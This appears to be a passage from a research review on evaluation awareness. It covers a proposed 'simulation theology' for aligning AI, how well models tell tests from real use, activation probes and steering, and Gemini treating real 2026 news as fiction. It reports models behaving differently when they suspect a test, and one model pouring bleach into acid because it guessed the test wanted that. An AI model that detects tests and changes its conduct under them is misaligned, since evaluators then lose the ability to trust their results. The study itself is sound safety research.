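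In *A testable framework for AI alignment*, Josef Habdank (2026), who works in data engineering, tries to fix this by telling the AI what the simulators want. Under his proposal, Simulation Theology, developers would teach AIs that our universe is a simulation meant to train humanity for work in the reality outside. They would learn that an all-seeing optimiser runs the simulation and may intervene or shut it down if an AI harms people, enslaves them or makes their lives too uniform. They would also learn that an AI can never leave the simulation, so its survival depends on humans doing well. Habdank proposes testing whether AIs that believe this deceive people less, without asking anyone to accept that it is true.

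Habdank's proposal is modeled on religion. Habdank cites research suggesting that people with psychopathic traits offend less if they believe in an all-seeing god, though with exceptions in some groups, and warns against assuming that the same holds for machines. The proposal conflicts with Cannell's, because Habdank wants every AI to hold the belief that Cannell wants to keep out of the test worlds.

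In a sealed world, the makers could make such a belief come true by punishing the agents themselves. Habdank's AIs would live in our world, where developers can't arrange for the laws of physics to fail at the right moment. Suppose the theology predicts an intervention with probability r each time an AI does serious harm. After n such acts with no intervention, the odds in favour of the theology have shrunk by a factor of

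(1 − r)ⁿ

If r is one in ten, 44 unpunished acts reduce the odds about a hundredfold, and an AI could learn of them from the news. If r is one in a thousand, the same reduction takes about 4,600 acts, but then the threat deters only an AI that fears the punishment at least a thousand times as much as it wants the prize. Habdank hopes that AIs will also find evidence for the theology in lucky coincidences, such as humanity's survival so far. But any AI that people build will find that people have survived, whether or not anyone is steering events, so their survival should do little to restore its belief.

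Habdank acknowledges that a superintelligent AI might reject the theology if it found a simpler account, and that an AI might only pretend to believe. The paper reports no experiments. Habdank proposes first fine-tuning existing models on the theology, measuring their honesty, and checking whether their written reasoning mentions the optimiser. A model that had only learned to talk about the optimiser would pass the last test.

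## How well current models tell tests and simulations from real use

Today's leading models are not sealed, and their training text already covers AI testing, including the idea that someone may be watching them. Studying them therefore can't show how an agent with no word for "computer" would fare in a simbox. They are a harder case for premise 4 because they have already learned the idea that Cannell wants to keep out, but researchers can measure how well they apply it.

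Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise when people are testing it. Researchers can measure it by asking the model, reading its written reasoning, or probing its activations. These methods often give very different results.

### Asking the model

Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement in 2025. As Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) recount in *EvalDetectBench*, Needham's team gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test looks more like a test to the model than a randomly chosen real conversation does:

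AUROC = P(s_test > s_real) + ½ P(s_test = s_real)

Models rated how likely each transcript was to be a test. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfectly separating tests from real use scores 1, the best results were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of models working as agents.

Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer models and 746 transcripts. For each model they chose up to five questions that brought out its ability best, such as whether the aim was to accomplish a practical task or to measure performance. They then averaged the answers:

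P(eval) = (1/K) Σ v_k

Twelve models answered questions about whether they were seeing a test, and their AUROCs were between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best in its family, so models seem to be getting better at recognizing tests.

Part of the score reflects which model wrote the answers rather than whether the conversation was a test. In a side experiment, all six models rated real conversations as most lifelike when Claude Opus 4.5 had written the answers. Differences between the answering models accounted for 11.25 per cent of the variation in ratings, and the range from 0.76 to 0.89 isn't corrected for this.

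A model's answer also depends on how the question is worded. On two benchmarks made of realistic work, GPT-5.4 answered "test" 0 to 5 per cent of the time when asked about the motive for the request, but more than 89 per cent of the time when asked where the same requests came from. Both answers are defensible, since a test can consist of real work.

Even an AUROC near 0.9 gives a model little reason to conclude that a particular conversation is a test. Suppose it flags 80 per cent of tests and 20 per cent of real conversations, which is roughly what an AUROC of 0.88 allows. If one conversation in 1,000 is a test, the odds that a flagged one is a test are

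(0.8 / 0.2) × (1 / 999) ≈ 1 / 250

If half of the conversations were tests, as might happen before a model's release, the same flag would be right four times in five. A chat model usually starts each conversation afresh, so it can't combine evidence from several conversations. An agent in a simbox could gather evidence over its whole life, and none of these measurements covers such a long period.

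### Suspicions that models write down

Asking a model whether it is being tested suggests the idea to it. Li and colleagues therefore treat the answers as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which they did not check. Reading the model's reasoning avoids the leading question but reveals only the suspicions that the model writes down.

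Developers publish some of these findings in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reported that the rate of written suspicion rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), 11 of 15 models stayed below 5 per cent in every condition. The tests differed too much for these figures to show which models are more suspicious.

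The same model can mention being in a test much more often in some conversations than in others. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, counted these mentions in a small Qwen model's reasoning about questions on self-interest and oversight. They normally appeared for 11 to 15 per cent of the questions, but for 75 per cent when the conversation began with 100 harmful medical exchanges. Kaplan had to replace the first list of search words because it also matched passages where the model was "evaluating" its options.

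A model that remarks more often on being tested isn't necessarily better at recognising tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model made about 30 per cent more such remarks than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and to a change in how the model phrased them. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced suspicion of being tested significantly more than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

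Some evaluators have decided they can't trust their own tests. Anthropic declined to publish full results on how Claude Haiku 4.5 handled staged opportunities for blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime (quoted in Willison 2025). The model had often remarked that it was being tested, and Anthropic expected that it had recognised many other tests without saying so. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability, and lists evaluation awareness among the things to weigh alongside such results. OpenAI has also cautioned that models' reasoning about oversight may not stay visible in what they write.

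### What the activations contain

In August 2026, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared written suspicion with activations in six open models of 7 to 49 billion parameters. They used 16 pairs of prompts in which one prompt announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. The average difference in activations gave a direction:

v = (1/16) Σ [a(real_i) − a(test_i)]

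Here a(x) is the list of activations at the last token of prompt x. To score a new prompt, the researchers measured how far its activations lay along v. In all six models, the probe at the best layer separated real users' messages from the questions of an honesty test with an AUROC above 0.7. At several other layers, some probes did worse than chance. The two kinds of prompt also differed in ways other than purpose, so a direction that tracked tidy wording might have separated them too.

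The models rarely mentioned what the probe detected. Heidari and colleagues had each model answer 1,000 questions from the honesty test three times, and an AI judge found no sign of suspicion in at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers. The probe also barely predicted which questions would lead a model to mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no stronger than a random direction could produce. However, all 1,000 questions came from the same test, which left little variation for the probe to pick up.

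The three methods disagree because they measure different things. A probe can find information that the network never uses, a direct question makes the model use it, and written reasoning shows only what the model writes down. If believing something means acting on it consistently, many of these models can recognise a test without believing that they are in one. This is somewhat reassuring for designers, but a single direct question can still lead the model to conclude that it is being tested.

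Heidari and colleagues also examined Olmo, a model family whose developers publish versions from each stage of training. The probe worked to some extent even on the version trained only to continue text. Its performance improved after fine-tuning on example answers and changed little after that. Models therefore seem to begin learning the distinction from ordinary text, and this is probably another thing their developers didn't intend to teach.

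### Recognising the form or the purpose

Models may recognise a test by its layout. Singh and Chaudhary asked six small models to classify prompts as tests or real use and to explain their answers (*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, September 2026). In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, more than 90 per cent of the reasons concerned the prompt's format or obviously artificial names. In models of around 12 billion parameters, about 60 per cent did, and about another 35 per cent concerned the prompt's purpose or came from remembering a known benchmark.

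A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so Singh and Chaudhary also calculated how much each token of a prompt contributed to the verdict in two of the models. The top 5 per cent of tokens accounted for about 70 per cent of the signal in the smaller model and about 45 per cent in the larger one. The lower share is what one would expect if the larger model considers the prompt as a whole. This agrees with the stated reasons, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

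The shift from format to purpose matters for premise 4 because a test's purpose, unlike its format, stays the same however somebody writes it. A model that considers why anyone would put it in this situation is reasoning much as Corcoran's madman did. All these models are tiny by the standards of late 2026, when the leading models presumably rely more on purpose.

### A robot arm in a simulated kitchen

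*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six leading models as robot controllers. In each of eleven tasks, following an ordinary instruction would cause harm because of something in the scene. For example, a colleague asks for a buffer solution, but the two bottles to be mixed hold bleach and hydrochloric acid, which together give off chlorine gas. In four of the six settings, the model received a description or picture and stated what it would do. In the other two, which Alt calls "closed-loop", it gave one command at a time and observed the result in a text log or in camera images from a simulated arm.

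A classifier checked the models' reasoning, where they returned any, for signs that they suspected a test. It found such signs in 19 per cent of the single-turn hazardous episodes and 6 per cent of the closed-loop ones.

| Model | Suspicion, single-turn | Suspicion, closed-loop |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 48% of 440 episodes | 19% of 220 |
| Kimi K3 | 16% of 440 | 7% of 220 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 12% of 440 | 1% of 220 |
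| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0% of 383 | 0% of 220 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% of 47 | 0% of 57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% of 29 | 2% of 46 |

Most of the suspicion came from DeepSeek, but the rate among the other models also falls, from about 9 per cent to about 2.5 per cent. The zeros are weaker evidence than they seem, because Claude's reasoning was available only in summary and the GPT models seldom returned any. Alt had also written the tasks to resemble ordinary work, so cruder tests would probably have aroused more suspicion.

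It is unclear why models were less suspicious when they controlled the arm. DeepSeek reasoned at greater length in the simulator than in any single-turn setting, so it could have mentioned the possibility of a test. Perhaps a world that responds to each command keeps a model's attention on the task. Danger doesn't seem to have been the main clue, because when DeepSeek only had to say what an imagined robot should do, it suspected a test in 61 per cent of the hazardous episodes and 80 per cent of the harmless ones.

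The models rarely remarked that the scene was simulated, although the camera images were not photorealistic. Cannell expected an agent raised in a cartoon world to find it normal, but these models had seen real kitchens in their training data. The result is encouraging for makers of simulated worlds but not conclusive, because a model may have recognised computer graphics and seen no reason to mention them. Alt's figures can't be used to tell whether a model did this or believed the scene was real.

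The three open models behaved somewhat better when they did suspect a test. DeepSeek took the harmful action in 24 per cent of the episodes in which it was suspicious and in 39 per cent of the others. But suspicion didn't always help. In one episode with the bleach and the acid, DeepSeek reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be correct, but it misjudged what the tester wanted, decided that "the eval probably wants the pour done", and poured.

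Researchers disagree about how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which models that voiced suspicion often behaved more safely, and an experiment in which adding or removing such reasoning changed how often models acted covertly. Kaplan cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which voiced suspicion had little effect. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) recommends distinguishing between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it, which may explain some of the conflict. Only recognition bears directly on premise 4, although action is the greatest concern for testers.

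### Real events taken for fiction

Models also make the opposite mistake and take something real to be fake. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got access to Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release and couldn't convince it that the year was 2025. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model's training data ended in 2024, that it had no internet connection at first, and that it accused Karpathy of trickery. It apologised once it could look up the date.

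Access to current information didn't always correct a model's mistakes about what was real. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post by the writer of a newsletter about AI, describes using the model to edit an issue. In its reasoning, the model treated the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario", partly because it was sure that GPT-5 didn't exist. In another conversation, it searched for recent news and still denied in its reasoning that Gemini 3 existed.

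*Gemini's Hypothetical Present* reported the same habit in February 2026. When asked about a broadcast that the American vice president had hosted, the model found news reports, judged them "almost certainly simulated", and concluded that it was in a test. Its final answers were still nearly always reasonable. It had no settled belief either way, since it answered as though the news were true after reasoning as though it were invented.

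Users have reported similar trouble with an earlier model in *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* and with a coding tool in *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*. These reports are all anecdotes and don't show how often the mistake happens.

The mistake is a reasonable inference from the training data. If the data ends in 2024, almost every passage in it that is set in 2026 is a story, a forecast or a misprint. A model that learns to treat such passages as unreal will rarely be wrong about its training data, but it will misjudge real use from 2026 on. Yudkowsky and Soares expected an AI to recognize the real world by its size and simple laws, but Gemini relied on the date. Its makers influenced what it took to be real by choosing when to stop collecting text, presumably without meaning to. One reader of *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* joked that if people kept the world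 weird enough, AIs would always assume they were in a test and behave.

### Changing the judgement from inside

Makers can also change this judgement without altering the data. Kaplan summarises an experiment by Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. When they adjusted its activations during a test, it behaved as it did with real users. Researchers had changed the Othello network's representation of the board in much the same way.

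Heidari and colleagues borrowed Hua's 16 pairs of prompts for their probe and tried a similar adjustment on four models:

x′ = x + αc

Here x is the original activations, c is the probe's direction scaled to the usual size of the activations, and α sets the strength and sign of the push. Pushing towards the "test" side increased suspicion in the models' outputs by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Pushing the other way didn't reliably reduce it, mainly because there was so little to begin with. Some stronger pushes made Qwen3-32B return nothing.

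The argument that makers decide what a system believes leaves out this method, because its second premise covers only the data and the learning method. So makers may have more control than the premises imply. Hua's result is a small working example of Soares's point that makers could alter the mind instead of the world. Hua's method also worked, while Sutradhar and Roger's tag had shown no clear advantage over an ordinary prompt, though Hua's team had trained the behaviour into the model themselves. The effects are less predictable in models without such training. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites a study by Abdelnabi and Salem in which similar adjustments changed safety-related behaviour by different amounts, and in different directions, from one model to another.

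This kind of adjustment leaves any clues in the prompt, so a more capable model might still reach the right conclusion by another route. It also lasts only as long as somebody applies it, because it doesn't change the parameters that produced the original judgement.
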